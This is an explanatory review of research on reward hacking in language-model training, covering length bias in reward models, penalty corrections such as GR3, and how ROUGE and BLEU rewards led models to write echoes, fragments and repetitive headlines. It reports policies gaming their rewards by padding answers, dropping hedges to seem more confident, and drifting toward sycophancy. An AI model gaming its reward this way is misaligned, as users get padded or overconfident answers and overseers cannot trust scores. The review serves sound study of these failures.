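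Lamparth and colleagues retested the method on five reward models and got a less encouraging result. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but that figure pools answers to all the prompts. Because a request for an essay draws longer answers than a request for a date, a pooled correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the correction works for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

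Among answers to the same prompt, the correction left all four newer reward models favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it left all five models favouring longer answers, and the correlation grew stronger in the four newer ones.

The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and used the corrected reward models to pick the best. The length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and one model's choices on GSM8K became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

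### Removing a length direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead edit the reward model's internal representation. Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The researchers recorded hidden states for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions, and subtracted the average of the second group from the average of the first. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $p$ that roughly represents verbosity. They then replaced each hidden state $h$ with

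$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This removes the part of $h$ along $p$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The reward model computes its score from $h'$ as usual, with no retraining.

In a test for length bias, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote three answers to each GSM8K problem: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184) and a wordier version of the correct one (477). A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short or the wordy version.

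All five reward models failed, though not all in the same direction. An older one, based on a network called DeBERTa, usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

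A developer therefore needs to know whether a reward model favours or marks down long answers before correcting it. Subtracting a length bonus from a model that already marks them down would make the fault worse. Removing the direction $p$ works in either case, because it takes out the model's sensitivity to verbosity whatever its sign. In the GSM8K test, this narrowed the gap for DeBERTa and the newer models without making them less accurate on concise answers. It also caused no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. When Lamparth and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind these tests, later used the edited reward models to choose among sampled answers, the choices improved with four of the five models and got worse with the other.

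The preference for length can also depend on the kind of prompt. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 with one of the five reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, its answers roughly doubled in length. They trained on chat prompts from Chatbot Arena, whereas Fein and colleagues ran their length test on school mathematics.

### Subtracting a penalty or multiplying by one

If the reward model still favours length, a developer can add a correction when computing the reward for each answer. The most common kind subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ per token:

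$$R' = R - \lambda \ell$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $\ell$ the length of the answer. Direct preference optimisation has a version of this too. Lamparth and colleagues note that a method by Park and colleagues (2024) would, with ideal training, produce the same policy as a fixed penalty per token.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty per token, $\lambda$, is 0.003. A correct answer of 400 tokens scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A wrong answer of 20 tokens scores 0 − 0.06 = −0.06, so it gets the higher reward because it is shorter.

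Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.001 fixes this pair, since the correct answer now scores 0.6 and the wrong one −0.02. It doesn't help when every answer in the group is wrong. Two wrong answers of 20 and 400 tokens score −0.02 and −0.4, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. A correct and a wrong answer in a group of two would get the same advantages, so however small the penalty, the update reinforces the short wrong answer as strongly as it would a correct one.

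Li and colleagues multiply instead. Their method, GR3 (for "group relative reward rescaling"), computes

$$R' = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the answers in the group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, the 400-token correct answer in a group averaging 210 tokens scores about 0.61. The 20-token wrong answer scores 0, because any multiple of zero is zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all score 0 and length has no effect on the update.

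In one set of experiments, subtracting a length penalty quickly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward at every penalty strength tested. Applying the penalty by multiplication instead let the task reward keep rising.

The formula only works if rewards can't be negative. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, a reward of −2 becomes about −1.5 for an answer of average length and −1.2 for one twice as long, so the longer of two equally bad answers would score higher. Scores from a reward model can fall below zero. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each score with that of a reference answer and converting the difference to a number between 0 and 1, though they say they do this for stability.

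Another option is to subtract the penalty only from correct answers. When the reward is either 1 or 0, this can be made equivalent to multiplying. For chat, where scores are continuous, someone has to choose the score above which answers are penalised. Li and colleagues tried several cut-offs, and all gave lower rewards than ordinary GRPO and shorter answers than the starting model.

How length is measured also matters. Li and colleagues tested a method by Arora and Zanette (2025) that penalises only correct answers and measures their length in standard deviations from the group's average. On an easy question, a model's answers are all about the same length, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens count as a large excess. A small reasoning model trained this way did about as well on hard competition problems as it did under ordinary GRPO. On an easier set, its accuracy was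 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on the penalty's strength, compared with 87.2% under GRPO. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote one garbled line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

A fixed limit caused the opposite problem. Cutting answers off at about 4,000 tokens barely affected accuracy on the easier set but lowered it from 41.0% to 32.5% on the competition problems, which presumably needed longer answers. GR3 measures length against the group's average, which is large for hard questions and doesn't shrink to zero on easy ones. The model trained with GR3 scored 88.7% on the easier set and 44.0% on the competition problems.

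### GR3 on chat answers

Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ in a short trial at the start of training, looking for the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length still scores at least as well as the group's average in about 99.9% of groups. This can't be guaranteed for every good answer, because when nearly all the answers in a group earn full marks, their order depends on length and some good answers must fall below average. The researchers drop groups in which every answer earns full marks.

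The trial gave an $\alpha$ of 0.33 for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat, where the penalty is very light. A chat answer with a reward of 0.9 and twice the average length loses only about 0.001 relative to an answer of average length with the same reward. That difference can change which answer ranks higher only when the two are almost equally good. But GRPO magnifies small differences when a group's scores are close, so even this light penalty can push the model strongly towards shorter answers.

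Here are the results for the two Qwen3 models, which Li and colleagues trained with the Skywork reward model:

| | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens, Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Mean tokens, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1% | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9% | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1% | 859 |
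| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2% | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5% | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8% | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6. With GR3's length penalty, the answers stayed at 1,178 tokens and the score reached 92.8. Most of the gain therefore came from the training, while the penalty achieved a similar score with half the text. If the Arena-Hard judge scores longer answers higher, the comparison favoured GRPO, which makes GR3's result more convincing.

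During the run, answers first grew longer and then shrank. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model improving its answers first and trimming them later. That would fit a penalty that matters mostly once answers are about equally good.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a length penalty can work without an obvious side effect. But the chat results cover only judged quality and length, not whether the models became more confident or made more factual errors. Another team found problems in those areas with the same reward model.

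DatologyAI changed the training data instead of the reward. It selected short, correct answers to train models that answer questions about images. Its 4-billion-parameter model used about 30 tokens per answer and averaged 69.1% accuracy, while Qwen3.5-4B used 1,284 tokens and averaged 70.4%. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. It did not test whether later training with a length-biased reward would make the answers long again. The formula for the optimal policy suggests that such a reward would lengthen answers less if the starting model's answers were consistently short, because the shift depends on how much those answers vary in length.

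### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, and did four 600-step runs at each setting with different random seeds.

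They tested factual knowledge with TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, and MMLU, where it picks one of several options. They also measured how confident the model said it was. These were the averages without a penalty and at the strongest one:

| | No penalty | $\lambda$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
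| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence was uninformative, so the fall from 0.72 to 0.65 removed about a third of the margin above chance. Accuracy on MMLU did not change, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, did not change significantly.

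In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes, rather than training with this reward model alone.

Lamparth and colleagues call what happened *reward bias substitution*. Suppressing one irrelevant feature doesn't stop the policy from raising its reward through another. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models often give higher scores to answers that don't hedge. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and compared them with direct ones. All five of their reward models, including the one in this experiment, scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty could therefore lead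 a policy to drop its caveats, which would raise its reward both by shortening the answer and by making it more direct.

This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Removing "I'm not entirely sure" makes an answer sound more confident but doesn't change whether it's correct. Perhaps the model had been using some of the extra words to work out the answer, which would also help explain why multiple-choice questions were unaffected. Or accuracy may have fallen because the penalty was subtracted, which can favour short wrong answers. The experiment didn't compare this with a multiplied penalty such as GR3, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

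The experiment also used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The four seeds make it less likely that the result is a fluke of one run, but they don't show how a larger model or a different reward model would behave. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens may be harsher than most developers would choose. TriviaQA accuracy is only one aspect of quality, since users also care about whether an answer is clear and sufficient. The experiment shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of damage, but not how often it does.

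A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Agreeing with someone probably takes fewer words than tactfully explaining why they were at fault. A reward for brevity could therefore favour agreement, although that did not happen to a measurable degree in the GRPO runs.

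### Why a fixed test set can't show that a fix worked

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers to see whether its scores still correlate with length and whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't tell from such a check whether the correction improved the reward model, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the set.

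The proof uses an artificial example in which an answer's length, confidence and quality can each be measured. The flawed reward adds all three, and the corrected reward adds only confidence and quality. In the test set, the three are unrelated to each other.

The effect of the correction on a trained policy depends on how the features are correlated in the starting model's answers. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, a reward for length also raises quality, and removing the reward loses that gain. If they tend to be worse, removing the reward improves quality. The calculation is the same as for the 80-token shift in the earlier example, except that it uses the covariance of length with another feature instead of the variance of length. With β at 1 and every feature scaled to a variance of 1, the change in a feature is its correlation with length, with the sign reversed.

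Here are four possible starting models:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real improvement |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, but confidence shifts too |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Displaced bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rewards and the test set are identical in all four rows, so every score that a developer could compute from them is identical too. What differs is the starting model, and the test set has no information about it. (Confidence falls in the two middle rows because longer answers are the more confident ones there. With a correlation of −0.5 it would rise instead, as it did in the GRPO experiment.)

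The proof only shows that such cases exist, and real features aren't this tidy. There is also an exception when the test answers come from the starting model and the developer knows β. The developer can then estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to the answers that training would make more likely. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model almost never produced.

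Experiments support this too, though. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy after PPO training.

### What researchers should measure instead

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the answers that a policy produces under it. A team would train two policies from the same starting model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected one, or use each reward model to choose the best of several sampled answers, and then compare the results. The researchers prove that this is enough to distinguish the outcomes if the team can measure true quality and every irrelevant feature that matters. This half of the proof nearly restates the definitions, since those quantities define each outcome, but measuring them is hard.

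At a minimum, they suggest tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another. Researchers should also report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores. A change of scale acts like a change in β but leaves the ranking of answers the same, so a test based on rankings would not detect it.

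Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference training, and found that none reported enough of it. Quality fell in at least one setting with five of the papers' methods, although for two of these the fall appeared only when they retested the methods. One of the five comes from Singhal and colleagues, whose attempts to stop answers from growing longer often lowered the win rate. Another is the method for removing a length direction, which three members of Lamparth's team had helped develop.

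Twelve of the other 25 measured the quality of a policy's answers and reported an improvement, but did not track enough other features to rule out a shift. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's answers. No paper checked whether the resulting policies had become more confident. Some of these corrections may still have worked as their designers claimed.

Checking more features takes more work and still leaves gaps. A model penalized for length might leave out a warning the user needed, or guess at an ambiguous request because guessing takes fewer words than asking a question and explaining why it matters. A team that tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy could miss both problems.

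## Why does rewarding word overlap produce echoes and fragments?

An overlap score counts the words a reply shares with a reference sentence, and when the question is factual, only one word in that sentence may give the answer. If the reference repeats six words from the question and adds a date, a reply that copies most of the six and omits the date can outscore a reply that gives only the date.

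Since 2016, several teams have trained models on overlap scores, and the models produced repetitive or broken text, though a 2025 experiment with one of the oldest scores went well. None of the experiments below shows a model learning to repeat the user's question.

### From shared words to a score

*Precision* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference contains "bridge" once, an answer that says "bridge" ten times gets credit for one match. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is high only when both are. For an answer of $c$ words, a reference of $r$ words and $m$ matches,

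$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Many programs first apply *stemming*, which cuts words down to a common root so that "collapse" and "collapsed" match.

ROUGE-N does this count for phrases of N words, so ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Some researchers use ROUGE to mean recall and others to mean F1, and papers aren't always clear about which. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as F1 but prints the formula for recall. The choice matters in training because extra words can't lower recall, so a reward based on recall alone doesn't discourage longer answers.

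BLEU is built on precision. If $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word phrases that also occur in the reference, then

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right)$$

Precision alone would favour very short answers, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP. It equals exp(1 − r/c) when the answer is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer.

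### The bridge question

Take the question "In what year did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?" and the reference answer "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940." These are the F1 scores of six possible replies, with stemming:

| Reply | F1 against the reference | F1 against the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The year the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| In what year did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse | 0.75 | 1 |
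| The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1950 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 | 1 | 0.75 |

"1940" has perfect precision, but it contains only one of the reference's seven words, so its F1 is 0.25. The echo in the second row also has seven words, and five of them match, which gives 0.71. Repeating the question word for word scores slightly higher.

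BLEU penalizes the short answer even more. The brevity penalty for a one-word answer with a seven-word reference is exp(−6), or about 0.0025, which is the most "1940" can score. The echo scores 0.61.

With F1 as the reward and β at 0.1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the echo relative to "1940" by a factor of about 100 over the starting model. It also raises the probability of the full correct sentence relative to the echo by a factor of about 17. A policy that can supply the date should therefore learn to write the full sentence, which is a good answer, but one that can't can still get most of the reward by writing the echo.

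If a developer scores overlap with the question instead, perhaps as a simple test of relevance, repeating the question earns the highest score. A full sentence with the correct date scores no better than the same sentence with the wrong one.

With a keyword list, the score depends on which words are on the list. If they are "Tacoma", "Narrows", "bridge", "collapsed" and "1940", the echo contains four of the five and the reply "1940" contains one. If the only keyword is "1940", the echo scores nothing, but the check is still easy to exploit because "It was not 1940" would get full marks, as would a list of every year in the century.

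### Why a fragment can beat a guess

In the table, the unfinished sentence "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in" scores higher than the same sentence completed with a wrong date, because precision drops for wrong words but not for missing ones.

Suppose the next word has a probability $q$ of matching the reference. Adding it increases the expected number of matches by $q$ and the total word count by one. The expected F1 goes up only if

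$$q > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

so the word has to have a better chance of matching than half the current score. For the unfinished sentence, that threshold is 46%. A policy that is less than 46% sure of the date will get a higher average reward by stopping at "in".

When the score is low, the same rule favours adding words. At an F1 of 0.25, a word needs only a 12.5% chance of matching to be worth adding, and "to" or "for" may well have that in a headline, whatever the story is about. This may partly explain why the model in Xu and Fung's *A Novel Repetition Normalized Adversarial Reward for Headline Generation* (2019) always wrote headlines of the maximum length when the reward was the F1 version of ROUGE-1. Xu and Fung switched to ROUGE-L as a result.

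Overlap scores also give little information about which word should come next. *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (Ding and Soricut, 2017) gives the example of a reference caption that contains both "a man" and "a street". After the word "a", a reward that averages ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 increases equally for "man" and "street", even if only one makes sense there. Ding and Soricut added ROUGE-3 so that the reward would take more context into account.

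### Removing the question's words

People who grade short answers by computer ran into the echo problem years before anyone trained chatbots, because students also repeat the question. In *Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions using Semantic Similarity Measures and Dependency Graph Alignments*, Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea (2011) addressed it with *question demoting*, which removes every word that occurs in the question from both the reference answer and the student's answer before comparing them.

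In the bridge example, this reduces the reference to "1940". The reply "1940" now scores 1. The echo has no words left, so it scores 0, as do the unfinished sentence and the wrong date.

It is a cheap fix, but it misses several things:

- **Negation.** "Not 1940" scores 0.67, while the correct reply "It fell in November 1940" scores 0.4 because it contains more unmatched words.
- **Paraphrase.** Suppose the reference is "The suspension bridge at Tacoma Narrows fell in 1940." Demoting leaves "suspension", "at", "fell" and "1940". The reply "The year the suspension bridge fell" scores 0.67 and "1940" scores 0.4, so an echo in different words wins again.
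- **Answers that appear in the question.** If the user asks whether the bridge collapsed in 1940 or 1950, demoting deletes the right answer along with the wrong one.

In *Fast and Easy Short Answer Grading with High Accuracy*, Sultan, Salazar and Sumner (2016) partly avoided the last problem by giving their grader similarity scores computed both with and without the question's words. The grader learned from marked answers how much weight to put on each score. A fixed reward doesn't learn its weights, so a developer would have to choose them.

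For short factual answers, it may be simpler to add "1940" as a second reference and use whichever gives the higher F1. The short reply then scores 1. The echo still scores 0.71, but it no longer beats a correct answer.

### Translations, summaries and captions

The early experiments used small networks built for one task. In most of them, the score went up, but people saw no improvement in the text or saw it get worse.

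In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues refined a translation model with reinforcement learning on a sentence-level variant of BLEU. On English to French, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16 on its 100-point scale. Human judges' average rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found that rewarding ROUGE alone made summaries less readable. They trained a model to summarise news articles, first by imitating reference summaries and then with ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE-1 rose from 38.30 to 41.16, but human ratings of readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. When they combined the ROUGE reward with continued imitation, ROUGE-1 was 39.87 and readability was 7.04. The continued imitation probably had much the same effect as a KL penalty.

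Xu and Fung saw similar problems when they trained a model to write headlines for *New York Times* articles. Their paper includes examples of bad headlines that scored high. For a story about a racing driver, the real headline was "benson penalized for his bad timing" and the model wrote "benson to the for ford". The model's headline had a ROUGE-L score of 0.358, because "benson" and "for" appear in the same order in both headlines, and two matches raise the score a lot when headlines are so short.

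In another example, repetition raised the score. The real headline was "edging closer to another title in manchester". Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote a fluent headline about Manchester United retaining their title, which scored 26.43 out of 100. After training on ROUGE, it wrote "manchester united to second title in manchester united", which scored 52.86. The second "manchester" is unnecessary, but it completes the series "to", "title", "in", "manchester", which matches the real headline.

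The averages over 2,000 test headlines were as follows. The repetition rate is the share of a headline's words that repeat an earlier word.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24.68 | 10.92 | 21.78 | 9.54% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 28.65 | 9.70 | 23.89 | 13.42% |
| ROUGE-L reward mixed with imitation | 26.64 | 11.87 | 23.54 | 10.28% |
| ROUGE-L reward with a repetition penalty | 27.51 | 9.39 | 23.54 | 4.23% |

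With the plain ROUGE-L reward, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L went up but ROUGE-2 went down. The model's output matched more of the individual words in the reference text but fewer of its adjacent word pairs, as one would expect from fragments.

The repetition penalty multiplied the reward by the share of words that were not repeats. This reduced repetition, but the model still wrote headlines that broke off, such as "for opera singer, a tenor to the", because removing repeated words doesn't make the rest a complete sentence.

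Xu and Fung therefore added a second network, trained to tell real headlines from generated ones, and report that the headlines were more natural. It isn't clear that this network caused the improvement. At the setting they found best, their formula gives the network's output almost no weight unless the estimated chance that a headline is real falls below about one in a million.

Ding and Soricut also trained a headline generator on ROUGE, and raised its ROUGE-L score from 35.2 to 37.8. The generator occasionally stuttered, as in "US R&B singer Marie Marie Marie Marie". They subtracted a point whenever a word repeated the one before it, and the example became "US R&B singer Marie Christina has ...". They applied this penalty both during training and when the finished model was writing, with a weight so large that it practically banned such repeats. The penalty would not have prevented the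 second "manchester united", because other words come between the two. They don't say how often the stutter occurred without the ROUGE reward, so the example doesn't show that ROUGE caused it.

Two scores used to train image captioning models, CIDEr and SPICE, caused similar problems. CIDEr compares phrases and gives more weight to rare ones, while SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that captions mention. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, reported that models trained on CIDEr often ended captions on a word like "a" or "with". Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr*, found that training on SPICE alone led to repeated phrases, and combined it with CIDEr to get more fluent captions.

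### ROUGE against a learned reward

Modern language models start out far more fluent, so they might resist this kind of damage. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, using GRPO to train two instruction-following Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The prompts asked for explanations, advice and other open-ended text, and the reference answers averaged 185 words.

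They compared ROUGE-L with PrefBERT, a small network they had trained to predict an answer's rating from 1 to 5, given a reference answer. They also tried a general reward model and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context instead of their spelling.

GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The larger model's answers averaged 3.59 before training, 3.37 after training on ROUGE-L and 3.98 after training on PrefBERT. Training on ROUGE-L lowered the smaller model's average much more, from 3.21 to 2.62, and cut the share of its answers rated 4 or 5 from 38.9% to 8.8%.

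Four of the researchers also rated the larger models' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. The reported overall averages are 3.31 for the ROUGE-L model and 3.21 for the untrained one. These figures don't match the paper's averages for the three sets of 50 prompts, which give overall averages of 3.20 for the ROUGE-L model and 3.27 for the untrained one. Either way the gap is small, so these ratings give no good reason to think that ROUGE-L helped the larger model or did it much harm.

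Rewarding ROUGE-L raised the share of repeated word pairs in the larger model's answers from 4.69% to 8.59%, even though the answers became slightly shorter. With PrefBERT as the reward, the share was 4.34%. But a version trained to imitate the references had a rate of 8.29%, so the repetition may come from making the answers more like these references rather than from rewarding word overlap itself.

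The ROUGE-L model also tended to give generic answers. When asked to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, it defined each term instead. That reply would share many words with a good answer. It is also the closest thing to an echo in these experiments, since it repeats the terms in the request without doing what the user asked.

Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak, because the average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training. An earlier draft, *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, shows how little the scores can differ. One prompt asked for 66 words in support of a petition to save *The Exorcist*. Human raters gave a 1 to a 688-word reply that objected to the request and a 4 to a 58-word reply that did as the prompt asked. Their ROUGE-L scores were 0.06 and 0.08.

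ROUGE-L did rank these two replies correctly, and because GRPO magnifies small differences, a narrow range of scores doesn't necessarily lead to small updates. But if many of the differences come from chance matches in wording, the updates will be noisy.

### Overlap rewards in 2026

Researchers still use ROUGE-L in training, usually alongside a stricter reward. *LambdaPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics problems with rewards for the correct answer, the right format and the ROUGE-L F1 score between the model's working and a reference solution. If only correctness is rewarded, an attempt that fails at the last step scores the same as nonsense. The ROUGE-L term is supposed to give the better attempt some credit.

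The correctness reward limits how much a policy can gain from copying vocabulary, except when every attempt in the group is wrong. If those attempts are formatted equally well, the ROUGE-L term determines which ones the update favours. A wrong attempt that uses the reference's terms could then score higher than one that used a different method and was nearly right.

The ROUGE-L term also favours shorter traces. If a trace contains every word of a 300-word solution in order, with other text in between, its F1 is about 0.14 when the trace is 4,000 words long and 0.07 when it is 8,000. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, their model solves a geometry problem in about 4,000 tokens, while one trained with ordinary GRPO uses about 8,000 without finishing. They credit their new way of calculating advantages, but the ROUGE-L term may have helped.

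On Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 76.5% across four benchmarks, compared with 75.4% for ordinary GRPO. Yuan and colleagues report that the ROUGE-L term contributed its own gain on a set of competition problems, though they show its size only in a chart. They didn't test whether the term made the model's working more repetitive or led the model to copy more from the problem.

Su and colleagues chose not to reward word overlap when training models to write and answer peer reviews of scientific papers. They point out that a review gets no credit for writing "inadequate" where the reference has "insufficient", but can score highly by using the reference's vocabulary to argue the opposite. They instead rewarded similarity to human reviews, as judged by a trained model, along with correct format, use of a search tool and citations that were actually retrieved. Training greatly reduced invented citations,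 but ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 0.140 to 0.135, so ROUGE-L alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Has any policy learned to echo the question?

The bridge example shows that some graders would reward an echo, but the claim that training on an overlap reward teaches a policy to echo is an inference from that arithmetic. None of these experiments measured how many of the question's words a policy repeated before and after training. They measured repetition within an answer, readability and general quality.

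The tasks also make echoes unlikely. A headline generator has no question to repeat. In the PrefBERT study, the references were so long that repeating a nine-word question in full could get an F1 of at most 0.09 against 185 words. Echoes should be most likely when the reference is a single sentence that restates the question, only one or two words of it are the answer, and the policy often doesn't know the answer. A small experiment could test those conditions.

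### When overlap works

The best evidence for overlap rewards comes from *BLEUBERI* (2025), by Chang, Kim and colleagues. (Chang also co-wrote the PrefBERT study.) The team first checked how often BLEU agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better, using 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The prompts had no reference answers, so the team had other language models write some.

Always choosing the longer answer matched people's preferences 65.1% of the time. BLEU with five references matched them 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% of a reward model with 8 billion parameters. BLEU's agreement with people depended heavily on the quality of the references. One reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, but references from a very small Qwen model gave only 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a strong model,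 but its references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers and gave only 69.5% agreement.

The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained on the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. An LLM judge compared the results on four benchmarks of instruction following. These are the averages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
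|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked almost as well as training with the reward model for the larger Qwen model, and slightly better for Llama. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement came from BLEU and not from GRPO alone. Models trained on BLEU were also less wordy and repetitive than those trained to imitate the same references.

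Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced which. One judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so the second rater preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. "Roughly comparable" seems fair, though the sample is small and the raters were not independent.

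An automatic check also rated the BLEU-trained model's claims as more accurate than the reward-model version's on two of three sets of questions, and about as accurate on the third. Chang and colleagues note that this check doesn't test whether a response answers the question, so it wouldn't detect an echo padded with facts.

BLEU did well here and ROUGE-L did badly in the PrefBERT study, but the difference in formula is probably not the main reason, because Chang and colleagues got comparable results when they rewarded an average of BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU's formula does give less reward for scattered matches, since it looks at phrases of up to four words, and its brevity penalty discourages fragments.

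The starting models may matter more. Chang and colleagues began with models that hadn't had the developers' instruction training, so the models could improve by imitating nearly any decent reference. The official instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the 44.6 that BLEU training reached. The PrefBERT study began with official versions like that one. Its references included Reddit answers and text from an older OpenAI model, and training a good model to match weaker text can easily make it worse. No experiment has varied only the starting model or only the references, so this explanation is a guess.

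Overlap is therefore safest as a reward when the references are better than what the policy already writes, about as long as a good reply should be, and numerous enough to cover different wordings. BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct solutions may share few words. Overlap is also a poor reward when one word, such as a date, a name or "not", decides whether the answer is right.

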